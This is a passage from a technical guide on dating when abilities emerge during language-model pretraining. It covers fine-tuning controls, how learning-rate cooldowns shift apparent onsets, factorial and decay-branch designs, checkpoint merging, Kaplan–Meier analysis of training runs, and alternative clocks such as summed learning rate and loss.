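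These small differences are uncertain because the team fine-tuned each checkpoint only once. It also used different benchmarks before and after fine-tuning, so some of the disagreement may come from the change in questions. Scores from the earlier and later checkpoints can't form a single learning curve because the earlier ones got two passes through the fine-tuning data and the later ones got one.

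The same report recommends testing each checkpoint in several formats and keeping the highest score, since the best format for programming problems changed during training. This makes it less likely that an unsuitable format will hide an ability, but more likely that a model will reach the threshold by luck. On the 200-question test used earlier, using three independent formats would raise a guessing model's chance of reaching 30% from 6.2% to about 17%. Researchers who use the highest score need a higher threshold, or new questions to confirm the onset.

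### Check whether fine-tuning taught the ability

Fine-tuning may create the ability it is supposed to reveal, and Snell and colleagues leave this possibility open. They found that changing each adapted weight matrix by only a rank-one matrix moved the onset about as far as full fine-tuning did. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, such an update has 8,192 adjustable numbers instead of 16.8 million. This makes it less plausible that fine-tuning taught the model a large body of knowledge, but a small update could still teach a simple skill.

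The best control for facts is to fine-tune the model on some facts and test it on others. Learning the capital of Japan in a multiple-choice format doesn't teach a model the capital of France, so if it then gets France right, it must have learned that fact in pretraining. The fine-tuning questions shouldn't reveal the tested facts indirectly, and the right answers should be spread evenly over the option positions. This control is weaker for skills such as arithmetic, because practice on some problems can teach a method that works on the others.

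Researchers should therefore also give the same fine-tuning to an untrained copy of the model, or to a checkpoint from long before the suspected onset. If that copy passes too, the fine-tuning is enough to teach the skill, and the test can't show when the skill emerged. If it fails, pretraining must have contributed something, though this could be a better ability to learn from the examples rather than the finished skill. The comparison should allow for simple guessing strategies. Snell and colleagues note that a model can score 2.6% on the math word problems by always giving the most common answer in the training set.

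*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) uses a different control, reinforcement learning with random rewards. Since the rewards don't depend on whether an answer is right, they can't teach the model which answers are correct. The study applied this method to 37 checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model on math problems. The training text could still teach the model something, so the study also varied the training inputs and the source of the responses to find out what produced the gains.

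A date measured after fine-tuning marks the first tested checkpoint at which a given amount of fine-tuning is enough for the model to pass the test. Because this date depends on the number of fine-tuning examples, researchers should report it for several amounts, including zero, and state the test format each time.

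## Separate the effect of the cooldown from learning

Two checkpoints tested with the same questions, scoring rule and fine-tuning can still be hard to compare if the trainer saved one while the learning rate was high and the other after lowering it. Scores often rise quickly during this cooldown. Anyone who mistakes the rise for new learning will date the capability to whenever the trainer scheduled the cooldown.

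### Why scores rise when the learning rate falls

A model with a single weight *w* is enough to show the main effect. Let the loss be lowest at *w* = 0, with

ℒ(*w*) = ½*hw*²,

where *h* is the curvature, which is larger when the sides of the valley are steeper. The exact gradient is *hw*, but each training step uses only one batch of text, so the measured gradient is *hw* + *ξ*, where *ξ* is a random error with mean zero and variance *σ*². A step with learning rate *η* gives

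new *w* = (1 − *ηh*)*w* − *ηξ*.

On average, *w* shrinks towards zero. But every step also adds a fresh error, so *w* never comes to rest. Its variance *V* follows the rule

new *V* = (1 − *ηh*)²*V* + *η*²*σ*²,

and stops changing when *V* = *ησ*² / (*h*(2 − *ηh*)). The average loss is then above its minimum by

½*hV* = *ησ*² / (2(2 − *ηh*)) ≈ *ησ*²/4 when *ηh* is small.

The excess loss is therefore proportional to the learning rate. If *h* and *σ* are both 1, it is 0.026 at a rate of 0.1 and 0.0025 at a rate of 0.01. The average value of *w* is zero in both cases, so the lower rate lets the weight settle closer to the minimum without adding any information about where the minimum is.

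A cooldown has to be gradual because the old noise takes about 1/(2*ηh*) steps to fade, which is 50 steps at the lower rate. If the trainer cut the rate straight to zero, *w* would stay where the last step left it, with the noise still present.

### Progress along a river valley

A real model is still learning while its weights bounce around. *Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates* (Wen, Li et al., 2024) describes the loss as a steep-sided valley with a river running gently downhill along the bottom. Movement along the river is lasting progress, and height above it is excess loss from noise. A high learning rate moves the model along the river faster but keeps it bouncing higher up the sides.

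Under simplifying assumptions, including a straight river and plain gradient descent, they prove that progress along the river depends on the sum of all the learning rates so far. The model's height above the river is proportional to the current rate, as in the one-weight model. During a long phase at a high learning rate, the model can travel far along the river while its loss stays well above the river's level, until the cooldown lowers it.

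They tested this on a language model with 124 million weights, using checkpoints taken after 20 and 25 billion tokens. They mixed the weights of the two checkpoints in different proportions and measured the loss of each mixture. When the learning rate had stayed constant between the checkpoints, mixtures near the middle had a lower loss than either checkpoint, as we would expect if the checkpoints lay on opposite sides of a valley. When the learning rate had fallen between them, the loss declined smoothly from the earlier checkpoint to the later one.

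Belloni, Noci and Orvieto (2026), in *Universal Dynamics of Warmup Stable Decay*, found both patterns in a language model and in an image classifier with only 334,000 weights, so the effect doesn't depend on language or on the transformer design. They also discuss a rival explanation, in which a similar loss curve follows from general convex optimisation theory without the assumption of a river valley.

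### A formula for the loss under any schedule

Tissue, Wang and Wang (2024), in *Scaling Law with Learning Rate Annealing*, fitted a formula for the loss at any step *s* of a run:

*L*(*s*) = *L*₀ + *A* × *S*₁^(−*α*) − *C* × *S*₂.

*S*₁ is the summed learning rate, which can also serve as a clock:

*S*₁ = *η*₁ + *η*₂ + … + *η*ₛ.

*S*₂ measures how much the rate has come down, with a delay:

*S*₂ = *m*₁ + *m*₂ + … + *m*ₛ, where *m*ᵢ = *λm*ᵢ₋₁ + (*η*ᵢ₋₁ − *η*ᵢ).

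Here *m* starts at zero, and *λ* sets how long a fall in the learning rate keeps lowering the loss. With *λ* = 0, *S*₂ would be the total fall in the learning rate so far, which matches the proportionality in the one-weight model. Tissue and colleagues used 0.999, so each fall affects the loss for roughly 1,000 steps. They added the delay because, in their experiments, the loss changed direction some time after the learning rate did.

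For a model with 594 million weights (not counting its embeddings) and a peak rate of 0.0002, they obtained

*L* = 2.628 + 0.429 × *S*₁^(−0.550) − 0.411 × *S*₂.

After 20,000 steps at the peak rate, *S*₁ is 4, *S*₂ is 0 and the loss is 2.828. Another 2,000 steps at the same rate raise *S*₁ to 4.4 and lower the loss to 2.818. If the rate instead falls linearly to zero over those 2,000 steps, *S*₁ reaches only 4.2, but *S*₂ rises to 0.114 and the loss drops to 2.776. The cooldown improves the loss about five times as much as 2,000 more steps at the peak rate, and about 90% of its improvement comes from the *S*₂ term.

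The researchers fitted the formula to two runs of 20,000 steps and used it to predict runs of 60,000 steps with other schedules. The average error was about 0.2%, or 0.006 at this level of loss, which is much smaller than the 0.042 difference between the two endings. But the formula only describes the loss curve, and its *S*₂ term would look the same whether the cooldown removed noise or taught the model something it can learn only at a low learning rate.

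### How a cooldown moves an onset

Suppose a model passes some test once its loss reaches 2.78. The next table shows when this would happen, according to the fitted formula, if a 2,000-step cooldown started at different points.

| Start of the cooldown | Loss at that point | Onset (loss of 2.78) |
|---|---|---|
| Step 10,000 | 2.921 | None; the run ends at 2.859 |
| Step 20,000 | 2.828 | Step 21,900 |
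| Step 30,000 | 2.788 | Step 30,600 |
| No cooldown | – | Step 33,000 |

The model, data and high phase are the same in every row, yet the onset varies by more than 11,000 steps. The abruptness of the jump also depends partly on the cooldown shape the trainer chooses. In *Training Dynamics of the Cooldown Stage in Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rate Scheduler*, Dremov, Hägele and colleagues (2025) started cooldowns from the same checkpoint of a 210-million-parameter model and lowered the learning rate along differently shaped curves. The model's perplexity, the exponential of its loss, roughly followed the shape of each curve. An abrupt improvement may therefore reflect an abrupt fall in the learning rate.

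A long phase at a high learning rate can also hide progress. In the example, a 2,000-step cooldown started at about step 19,300 or later would reach a loss of 2.78, which the run without a cooldown doesn't reach until step 33,000. For the 13,700 steps in between, an observer who tested only the high-rate checkpoints would miss an ability that a short cooldown could have brought out.

Raising the learning rate has the opposite effect because it shrinks *S*₂. In the smaller Olmo 3 model, the rate rose about sevenfold when midtraining began. Scores could fall soon after such a rise even if the model had forgotten nothing.

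### A jump wherever the trainers put it

Liu, Kawahara and colleagues (2026) report a case in *LLM-jp-4* that separates the effect of the learning rate from that of the data. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model for Japanese, English and other languages, and held the learning rate constant for most of the first 6.3 trillion tokens. From this run they started three branches, each of which lowered the rate to zero over 100,000 steps, or about 0.21 trillion tokens. The branches ended near 2.1, 4.2 and 6.3 trillion tokens.

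Benchmark scores rose quickly in all three branches once the trainers began lowering the learning rate, whereas the main run improved steadily. The data mixture was the same throughout, so better data can't explain the jumps, which came about 2 trillion tokens apart. Someone who had only the last branch would have seen a single jump after about 6.1 trillion tokens and might have taken it for a stage in the model's development.

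The trainers then moved to a mixture with more mathematics and code. Scores improved gradually until the final cooldown began, after about 10 trillion tokens, and then rose sharply again. The rise was especially large on math word problems and on difficult reasoning tasks that the model answers with written steps. Without the earlier branches, the rise could easily have looked like reasoning emerging late in training.

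### When better data arrive at the same time

Covenant-72B, a 72-billion-parameter model that participants trained together over the internet, is harder to interpret because its learning rate and data mixture both changed in the last phase of training (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, *Covenant-72B*, 2026). The trainers raised the learning rate and then lowered it quickly, while switching from ordinary web text to a more carefully chosen mixture of about 27% instruction data, 20% synthetic web text, 15% code and 13% mathematics, with ordinary web text making up the rest.

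| Test | Before, at step 6,100 | After, at step 6,190 |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 62.5 | 67.1 |
| ARC-Challenge | 56.4 | 56.8 |
| WinoGrande | 75.7 | 75.9 |
| ARC-Easy | 81.2 | 80.9 |
| OpenBookQA | 44.4 | 44.0 |
| PIQA | 82.2 | 81.6 |
| HellaSwag | 81.4 | 80.6 |

Each of these steps combines 30 ordinary training steps from every participant. The whole phase took 14.2 billion tokens, or 1.3% of the run, so a threshold of 65% would put the onset of MMLU ability at the very end of training.

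The uneven changes suggest that noise removal isn't the whole explanation, since less noise should improve most scores at least a little. Some of the declines are tiny (OpenBookQA's 0.4-point drop is two of its 500 questions), but MMLU's gain is about 650 questions. The main phase also used a cosine schedule designed to end at a tenth of the peak learning rate, so most of the noise had probably gone before the last phase began. The new data therefore likely caused much of the gain. The instruction data may have improved the model's handling of MMLU's multiple-choice format as well as its knowledge.

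Earlier in the same run, the loss and several scores had begun to level off, so the trainers cut a second learning rate from 1 to 0.65. This rate scales the combined updates from all participants. They found that the cut helped. When a plateau ends after such a change, the model hasn't necessarily entered a new stage.

### A midway checkpoint is not a finished shorter run

With a cosine schedule, the cooldown has no clear starting point. If the learning rate ends at 10% of its peak, it is at 87% a quarter of the way through training, 55% at halfway and 23% at three quarters. By the one-weight formula, the halfway checkpoint has about 5.5 times as much excess loss from noise as the finished model. Some of this excess disappears between any two later checkpoints, so the learning curve always combines the effects of learning and the falling rate.

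DeepMind's Chinchilla project reported in 2022 that a cosine schedule works best when it ends exactly when training does, and the MiniCPM researchers later found the same. Hägele, Bakouch and colleagues (2024) confirmed this in *Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations*. They warned that a checkpoint from partway through the schedule understates what the model could do with that much training. They also advised against extrapolating the loss curve past the end of the schedule, because the steep final improvement comes from the falling learning rate and won't continue once the rate stops falling.

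Qi, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *EvoLM*, measured how large this understatement can be. They trained models for 20 and 40 billion tokens with complete schedules and compared them with checkpoints taken at the same token counts from a 160-billion-token run. They fine-tuned every model on the same number of examples and tested it on the two easiest levels of MATH, a set of competition problems. The MATH columns give pass@16, the percentage of problems with at least one right answer among 16 samples.

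| Model | Accuracy before fine-tuning | MATH level 1 | MATH level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 billion tokens, completed run | 46.43 | 17.85 | 15.10 |
| 20 billion tokens, from the longer run | 46.07 | 11.44 | 12.64 |
| 40 billion tokens, completed run | 49.38 | 17.96 | 14.88 |
| 40 billion tokens, from the longer run | 49.06 | 9.38 | 8.72 |

If onset is defined as scoring 15% on level 1, the completed runs reach it by 20 billion tokens, while the longer run has not reached it by 40 billion. The longer run's score fell between the two checkpoints. With 437 level 1 problems, the 8.6-point gap at 40 billion tokens has a sampling error of about 2.3 points, so the choice of problems is unlikely to explain the gap. Differences between training runs could still contribute, since the comparison uses one run of each kind.

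The accuracy column comes from multiple-choice tests of common sense and science, where the gap was only about 0.3 points, so a small gap on one test doesn't rule out a large one on another. The results also mean that giving every checkpoint the same fine-tuning doesn't make up for a missing cooldown. Qi and colleagues name data repetition as another possible cause, so the learning rate may not explain the whole gap.

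### Three explanations for a late jump

A jump in performance during the cooldown can come from progress that was already in the weights but hidden by noise. It can also come from learning that requires a low learning rate, or from better data.

Wen and colleagues built an artificial language to show why a model may need a low learning rate to learn some things. The model has to learn how common each first name is in each of several cities. Large updates quickly make it confident about a city where nearly everyone is called Ken. If ten names are equally common, the model has to match their frequencies, and large updates push the probabilities too far towards whichever name came up last. The curvature of the loss for a city is one minus the sum of its squared name frequencies, which is about 0.02 where 99% of people are called Ken and 0.9 where ten names are equally common. Training at a high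 learning rate taught the model the predictable names, and decaying the rate improved its predictions for the varied ones.

Belloni and colleagues found related evidence in real training when they compared how the weights moved just before and just after the cooldown began. The later movement lay more along directions of high curvature. They suggest that smaller steps let the model follow steep paths it had been jumping across.

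The boundary between these two explanations isn't sharp. In the artificial language, a high-rate model may already be fluctuating around the right frequencies, in which case the decay only removes noise. One check is to average the weights of several high-rate checkpoints, which cancels noise without further training. If the averaged model has the ability, the checkpoints already contained the information. If only a real cooldown brings out the ability, low-rate learning becomes more likely, though averaging may also fail for other reasons.

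Another check, similar to the control for fine-tuning, is to keep the tested facts out of the cooldown data.

### The factorial test

To separate the learning rate from the data, the trainer can start four runs from the same checkpoint and give them the same number of tokens. Two keep the high rate, one on the old data and one on the new. The other two lower the rate, again one on each kind of data. Suppose they end with these scores:

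| | Old data | New data |
|---|---|---|
| High rate | 40% | 43% |
| Falling rate | 46% | 55% |

The run with the high learning rate and old data shows what extra training alone achieves. Compared with that run, lowering the rate adds 6 points and changing the data adds 3. Doing both adds 15, which is 6 more than the separate gains combined. This interaction could mean that the model benefits from the new data mainly at a low rate. The starting checkpoint and the run that changed both are not enough to divide the gain among these causes. OLMo 2's jump on writing instructions during midtraining has this problem.

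All four runs should start with the same optimiser state and use the same batch size. Repeating them with different data orders would show how much the scores vary by chance. The size of the interaction also depends on the metric, so the trainer should compute it for a continuous score as well as for accuracy. If no run passes the test, the trainer can learn little about either cause from four scores near zero.

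Trainers already use factorial designs to choose data. Liu and colleagues tested five changes to LLM-jp-4's training mixture with eight continuations from the checkpoint at 3.8 trillion tokens. Only adding a mathematics corpus met their criteria for a useful improvement, and it did so on one of two benchmark suites. Eight runs are too few to test every combination of five changes, so the estimated effect of each change includes interactions between others. Liu and colleagues accepted this because they expected the interactions to be small. The interaction between learning rate and data may be the main question when dating a capability, so that work requires runs with all four combinations.

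### Decay branches at several points

To date an ability rather than explain a jump, the trainer can start learning-rate decay branches from several points in the high-learning-rate phase and test the model at the end of each. Every tested model has then completed a cooldown, so differences between them reflect how far the main run had progressed when each branch started.

The branches need cooldowns of the same length and shape, on the same data. In the formula of Tissue and colleagues, a cooldown of 2,000 steps lowers the loss by 0.047 through the *S*₂ term, and one of 10,000 steps lowers it by 0.074. If later branches had longer cooldowns, they would look better for that reason alone. The best length is uncertain. Hägele and colleagues found that a 124-million-parameter model gained little from extending the cooldown beyond about 20% of the run. In a run of 200,000 steps, however, a cooldown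 over the last 5% nearly matched a full cosine schedule.

Each LLM-jp-4 branch used about 3.3% as many tokens as the first training phase. Three branches add little training, especially as the last one produced the finished model for that phase. A branch every 0.21 trillion tokens would double the number of tokens used in the phase. As with ordinary checkpoints, the trainer can start with a few widely spaced branches and add more where the ability appears, if the main run's high-learning-rate checkpoints still exist.

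A branch also trains the model further. If a branch that runs from 1.9 to 2.1 trillion tokens passes the test, the ability was present by 2.1 trillion in a model with a cooldown of that length. The ability might already have been in the weights at 1.9 trillion, or the model might have learned it during the branch. The report should therefore give the token counts where the branch starts and ends.

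A lower learning rate doesn't improve every score either. Hägele and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens and found that some benchmark scores rose when the cooldown began, while others didn't. Letting a cosine schedule fall to zero instead of 10% of the peak gave a slightly lower average benchmark score (45.88 against 46.26), although it had improved the loss in their smaller experiments. The size of the cooldown effect therefore has to be measured separately for each benchmark.

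### Merging checkpoints as a cheap substitute

Merging averages the weights of several checkpoints from the same run and requires no further training. In the one-weight model, the average of four independent high-rate checkpoints has a quarter of the variance of a single checkpoint, and so a quarter of the excess loss.

*WSM* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows how merging checkpoints imitates a cooldown. In an equal average of four successive checkpoints, the training before the first counts in full because all four contain it. The updates between the first and second count for three quarters because three checkpoints contain them, and the updates in the next two intervals count for a half and a quarter. The merged model is therefore the first checkpoint plus later updates that shrink in equal steps, much as they would under a falling learning rate. The imitation is imperfect because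 the model computed those updates while its parameters were bouncing around at the high rate. In a real cooldown, it would have had different parameters and received different gradients.

The researchers tested merging on a model with 16.3 billion weights, of which it uses 1.4 billion for each token. At 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 trillion tokens, they compared a real cooldown over 100 billion tokens with a merge of four checkpoints from the preceding 100 billion. The merged models' benchmark scores closely followed those of the cooled models, without the 500 billion tokens of extra training that the five cooldowns required. In a separate experiment, a merge of 16 checkpoints from a stretch of 80 billion tokens scored 57.1 on mathematics and 64.7 on code, compared with 55.1 and 61.7 for a single checkpoint.

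Whether merging fully replaces a cooldown depends on whether it is judged by loss or by benchmark scores. Hägele and colleagues found that averaging greatly lowered the loss of a model trained at a high learning rate, but not to the level reached by a real cooldown. In Tian and colleagues' main comparison, which used better data for both methods, the merged model had a slightly higher loss than the cooled one (0.697 against 0.675) but a higher average benchmark score (63.95 against 62.67). They chose the best-scoring checkpoint for each method, which may favour the method with more checkpoints to choose from.

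Merging checkpoints can also help when a model's trainers used a cosine schedule and published only its checkpoints. Hägele and colleagues found that averaged checkpoints from partway through a cosine run had nearly the same loss as completed shorter runs. Outside researchers could therefore correct part of the understatement without training the model.

The main drawback of merging for dating is that a merge averages over a stretch of training, so it can date an ability too late. If an ability appears abruptly between the third and fourth of four checkpoints, only a quarter of the change reaches the merged weights, and the merged model may fail a test that the fourth checkpoint passes. A wider window removes more noise but lengthens the delay. A researcher can use merges to find the approximate onset, test the unmerged checkpoints around it, and reserve real decay branches for the interval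 where the merged and unmerged models disagree.

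## Account for schedules that change when learning happens

A learning-rate schedule can also change when a model learns something, or keep the model from learning it before the run ends. The measured onset is then real, so averaging checkpoints won't correct it, but the same model could have a very different onset under another schedule.

### One model under three schedules

In *The Orthogonalized Read Is a Removable Training Scaffold for Recurrent Memory*, Aquino-Michaels (2026) trained a small recurrent model (about 78,000 weights) that keeps what it has read in a fixed-size memory. Each input contained pairs of tokens scattered among distractors, and when the first token of a pair came up again, the model had to produce the second. Accuracy stayed near 3%, the chance level, for hundreds or thousands of steps and then climbed sharply, usually to above 90%. Aquino-Michaels calls this climb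 an escape and dates it to the first test with at least 80% accuracy.

The table compares three schedules with the same peak rate (0.003) and the same 16 seeds. We calculated the last column assuming that the cosine schedules fall to zero.

| Schedule | Runs solved by step 2,000 | Summed learning rate by step 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine over 2,000 steps | 3 of 16 | 3.0 |
| Cosine over 4,000 steps | 11 of 16 | 4.9 |
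| Constant | 8 of 16 | 6.0 |

Stretching the cosine schedule turned eight failed runs into successes and no successful run into a failure. If the schedule made no difference, the chance of all eight changes going in the same direction would be less than 1%. By step 4,000, 13 runs had succeeded under the stretched schedule. Under the constant learning rate, five more runs were partway through their escape at step 2,000, with accuracies of 57–70%.

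Aquino-Michaels was testing a change to how the model reads its memory, which an earlier study had reported greatly improved recall. Under the original schedule, the change raised the number of solved runs from 3 to 9, but switching to a constant learning rate without the change raised it to 8. With the stretched cosine, the modified model solved all 16 runs by step 4,000, and its median escape came at step 1,200, compared with 1,600 for the ordinary model. The modification speeds up learning, but much of its advantage in the original comparison came from a schedule that didn't suit the ordinary model.

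### Runs cut off by the budget

A run counts as solved by step 2,000 if its escape time is 2,000 steps or less. The other runs are right-censored, so a low share of solved runs can mean that a model learns slowly, not that it can't learn. When Aquino-Michaels trained the ordinary model for 12,000 steps at a constant learning rate, it solved the task in 14 of 16 runs.

A Kaplan–Meier curve estimates the share of runs that haven't yet escaped, and it uses each censored run for as long as that run lasted. If *d*ᵢ runs escape at time *t*ᵢ, out of *n*ᵢ that were still running and hadn't escaped, then

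share not yet escaped by *t* = the product of (1 − *d*ᵢ/*n*ᵢ) over all escape times up to *t*.

Suppose a researcher starts ten runs, and two escape at step 1,000. Two others stop at step 1,200 because their computer time runs out. Of the remaining six, three escape at step 1,500. The estimated share that has not escaped by then is (1 − 2/10) × (1 − 3/6) = 40%, so an estimated 60% have escaped. Counting the two stopped runs as failures would give 50%, and leaving them out would give 62.5%.

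If every run stops at the same step, the curve's final estimate is just the share of runs solved. The curve still shows when the escapes happened, and researchers can compare two curves with a log-rank test, which uses all the escape times. But a curve can't show what would have happened after the last observation. For example, if only 3 of 16 runs are solved, researchers can't estimate the median escape time.

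The method also assumes that runs that stopped early had the same prospects as those that continued. This assumption is reasonable when computer time runs out, but not when training fails. In one of Aquino-Michaels's experiments, 19 of 24 ordinary runs at a learning rate of 0.01 collapsed to below chance. If the two stopped runs in the example had collapsed for good, the right share would be 50%, because they could no longer escape. Aquino-Michaels treated collapsed runs as censored and listed this as a limitation. A separate count of collapses lets readers see how much treating them as censored might matter.

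The Kaplan–Meier curve doesn't correct for a falling learning rate. As the rate approaches zero, runs that haven't escaped become less likely to do so, and the curve flattens as if they couldn't learn the task. Extra steps at the final rate might not help them. Only training under another schedule can show whether they would have escaped.

### What the failed models had learned

Aquino-Michaels also examined the memories of failed models. A linear decoder, fitted on some sequences and tested on others, predicted the second token of each pair from the memory and the model's internal code for that pair. It was correct 52% of the time, compared with about 5% when given the code for a different pair. The models themselves answered correctly only 3–14% of the time. In ordinary models that had solved the task, the decoder was correct 88% of the time.

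The failed models had therefore stored about half of the associations in a form that a simple decoder could read, but hadn't learned to retrieve them. Recall requires both storage and retrieval, which may begin at different times. A failed run therefore doesn't show that the model learned nothing, and the sharp rise in accuracy doesn't show when storage began.

The decoding doesn't date it either, because it compares failed and successful models instead of following one model through training. This kind of memory also writes associations by design, so decoding an untrained copy would help show how much of the 52% came from training. The failed models also didn't have a finished ability that a better way of reading the memory could reveal. Adding the modified read to 12 models at chance, without further training, left all 12 at chance.

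### Learning delayed by a high rate

In the recall task, lowering the learning rate too soon prevented learning, but a high rate can also delay learning until the trainer lowers it. Li, Wei and Ma (2019), in *Towards Explaining the Regularization Effect of Initial Large Learning Rate*, proved this for a two-layer network and an artificial dataset with two kinds of pattern. The first kind is noisy but easy to fit. The second has little noise, but fitting it requires a precise arrangement of active units, which the large, noisy updates at a high rate keep disrupting. A network that starts at a high rate therefore learns the first kind and picks up the second only after the rate drops. Training at a low rate from the start reverses that order.

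The researchers found a similar effect in an image classifier. They added a small patch of pixels that indicated the right category to 64% of the training images, left 20% unchanged and replaced the other 16% with the patch alone. A network trained with a low learning rate learned to use the patch almost immediately. A network trained with a high rate learned to use it only after the researchers lowered the rate at epoch 30 (an epoch is one pass through the training data). The date when this skill appeared in the second network therefore depended on when the researchers chose to lower the rate.

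*How Does Learning Rate Decay Help Modern Neural Networks?* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2019) describes a schedule then common for image networks, which divided the learning rate by ten every 30 epochs. Accuracy rose sharply after each drop, so the learning curve seemed to have stages. The paper also reports that, in tests on artificial data, lower rates helped the network learn more complex patterns, in which categories had 100 variants instead of 10.

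They rejected the simpler explanation that a lower rate only stops the weights from bouncing around a minimum. If that were all, they argued, the best accuracy before a rate drop should match the accuracy after it, but it was much lower. This argument is weak for a large network. A single fluctuating weight sometimes passes through its best value, but a million weights fluctuating independently almost never do so together. If each contributed equally to the excess loss, the total would typically vary by only about 0.14% around its average. The network could therefore stay well below its best accuracy even if the weights were centred on the right values.

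In another of their experiments, where each step used the whole dataset, lowering the learning rate made almost no difference. This suggests that noise from small batches matters, but it doesn't show whether the noise hides learning or prevents it. The later work on cooldowns in language models found signs of both.

### Steps, tokens and summed learning rate

Whether two onsets differ can depend on how training time is measured. Steps and tokens are proportional when batch size is constant, but the summed learning rate also accounts for the size of the updates.

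Suppose a score rises from 10% to 90% of its total gain as the summed learning rate goes from 3.5 to 4.5, with the midpoint at 4. The table shows the steps at which this happens for schedules with a peak rate of 0.001.

| Schedule | Midpoint (step) | Transition width (steps) |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| Linear warmup over 2,000 steps, then constant | 5,000 | 1,000 |
| Cosine to zero over 20,000 steps | 4,140 | 1,120 |
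| Cosine to zero over 10,000 steps | 4,820 | 1,980 |
| Cosine to zero over 6,000 steps | Never | – |

The warmup delays the onset by half its own length. The shortest cosine run never reaches the onset because its summed rate ends at 3, although the run is 2,000 steps longer than the constant-rate run needs to reach the midpoint. In the 10,000-step cosine run, the transition takes nearly twice as many steps as it does at a constant rate, because the learning rate is falling as the score rises. At any moment,

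gain per step = learning rate × gain per unit of summed learning rate.

The choice of x-axis can therefore change how abrupt a curve looks. When a cosine schedule lowers the learning rate to zero, the last tenth of the training steps takes up only 0.16% of a summed-learning-rate axis. A steady improvement over those steps looks about 60 times steeper than on a step axis and could pass for a jump. Scores often improve at this point because noise is fading, so the summed rate is a particularly bad axis for judging late changes.

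### A law that depends on the summed rate

The summed rate isn't just a convenient rescaling, because some theories of training predict that progress depends on it. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions*, study how a model learns to give one token a probability close to 1. To do this, it has to spread out the raw scores from which it computes the probabilities. Let *β* be their spread and *τ* the summed learning rate. In the middle of training, the loss that remains to be removed is proportional to 1/*β*, so its slope is proportional to 1/*β*². If training follows the slope, then

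d*β*/d*τ* ∝ 1/*β*², which gives *β* ∝ *τ*^(1/3) and remaining loss ∝ *τ*^(−1/3).

The researchers calculated *τ* for Pythia checkpoints from the learning-rate schedule and subtracted a fitted constant from each model's loss. The later parts of the curves for different model sizes fell on nearly the same line, with exponents close to one third. The Chinchilla project, which measured training by the amount of data, had found an exponent of 0.28. The researchers attribute the difference to the Chinchilla runs' varying peak learning rates and schedules, so the amount of data wasn't exactly proportional to *τ*. Refitting those runs against *τ* would test this explanation.

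Under the one-third law, the second half of a run with a constant learning rate removes 21% of the remaining loss, because *τ* doubles. If the learning rate instead follows a cosine schedule down to zero, *τ* grows by only 22% in the second half, so the remaining loss falls by about 6%. Someone counting steps could wrongly conclude that learning has almost stopped. Real cosine runs usually improve more than this near the end because noise also fades, an effect the theory leaves out.

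### Where the summed rate fails

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Learning Rate Schedules under Functional Scaling Laws*, use a formula that includes the noise. It describes a regression problem, up to constant factors, but earlier work found that the same form also fits language-model training:

excess loss ≈ *A*(*τ*) + Σⱼ *K*(*τ* − *τ*ⱼ) × *η*ⱼ².

The first term falls as the model learns and depends only on the summed learning rate *τ*. In the second term, each step *j* adds noise in proportion to the square of its learning rate *η*ⱼ, and *K* is the fraction of that noise that remains after further training. Two runs with the same summed rate can therefore have different losses, depending on when their rates were high. *Daedalus-150M* (2026) describes a language model whose loss barely moved from about step 20,000 to step 68,461, while the learning rate stayed at its peak. Nearly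 all of the remaining improvement came when the rate fell, after an observer had mistaken the plateau for a stall.

Noise can also change the date of an ability itself. In Aquino-Michaels's experiments, some runs at a rate of 0.001 escaped after a smaller summed rate than runs at 0.003 needed. Aquino-Michaels also varied the batch size *B* and estimated the chance that a run that hadn't escaped would do so in the next interval. This chance grew roughly as

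*η*^3.0 × (*η*²/*B*)^(−1.65),

where *η*²/*B* measures the noise. Doubling the batch size at the same learning rate therefore tripled the chance of escape, whereas the summed rate as a clock predicts no change. The two powers of *η* nearly cancel, which is why a higher rate alone didn't reliably bring the escape forward.

The optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates, also affects which clock best measures training progress. SignSGD moves every weight by the same amount and uses only the sign of its gradient to choose the direction. For this optimiser, *When and How SignSGD Outperforms SGD* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) derives the clock √*B* × summed learning rate, where *B* is the batch size. Larger batches make the sign more reliable, so each step achieves more. At the same learning rate, quadrupling the batch size would double the training time covered by each step.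 Adam, a standard optimiser for language models, behaves partly like SignSGD. The derivation is for a regression problem, but language-model experiments also suggest that this clock describes sign-based optimisers better than the summed learning rate alone.

Weight decay also affects how much training changes a model per step, because it shrinks the weights slightly at every step, and an update of a given size changes small weights proportionally more than large ones. *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses an effective learning rate, which is the learning rate divided by the overall size of each weight matrix. When two runs had the same effective rate at every step, their losses typically differed by 0.0025, even though their learning rates and weight sizes were very different. Changing the seed changed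 the loss by 0.011 to 0.016. The losses matched less closely in models with different normalisation layers, which rescale signals inside the network, and when the learning rate and weight sizes changed rapidly.

These experiments matched the whole effective schedule, so they don't show that its sum is enough to determine the loss. They also measured loss, not when individual abilities emerged. The learning rate may also become too small for the model to keep learning. *K2-V2* (2025) describes a training run in which the overall size of the weights stopped changing once the learning rate fell below 1.5 × 10⁻⁶, possibly because of limited numerical precision. The summed rate kept growing even though learning may have stopped.

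### Loss as a clock

Loss is another possible measure of training progress. Du and colleagues plotted benchmark scores against pretraining loss and found that models of different sizes, with the same data, tokenization and architecture, followed nearly the same curve. Daniels, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall*, found a similar pattern in small transformers that had to recall and continue number sequences. Larger models learned to recall after fewer training examples, but in one test all four sizes did so at a loss of about 0.065. In another, the smallest model improved at a loss about 0.02 higher than the rest.

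Loss is a less reliable measure of training progress when the schedule itself changes the loss, as a cooldown does. If an ability depends on information that the cooldown doesn't add, it will emerge at a lower loss in a run with a cooldown than in one without. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that models with more decay generally had lower loss but didn't always do better on tasks.

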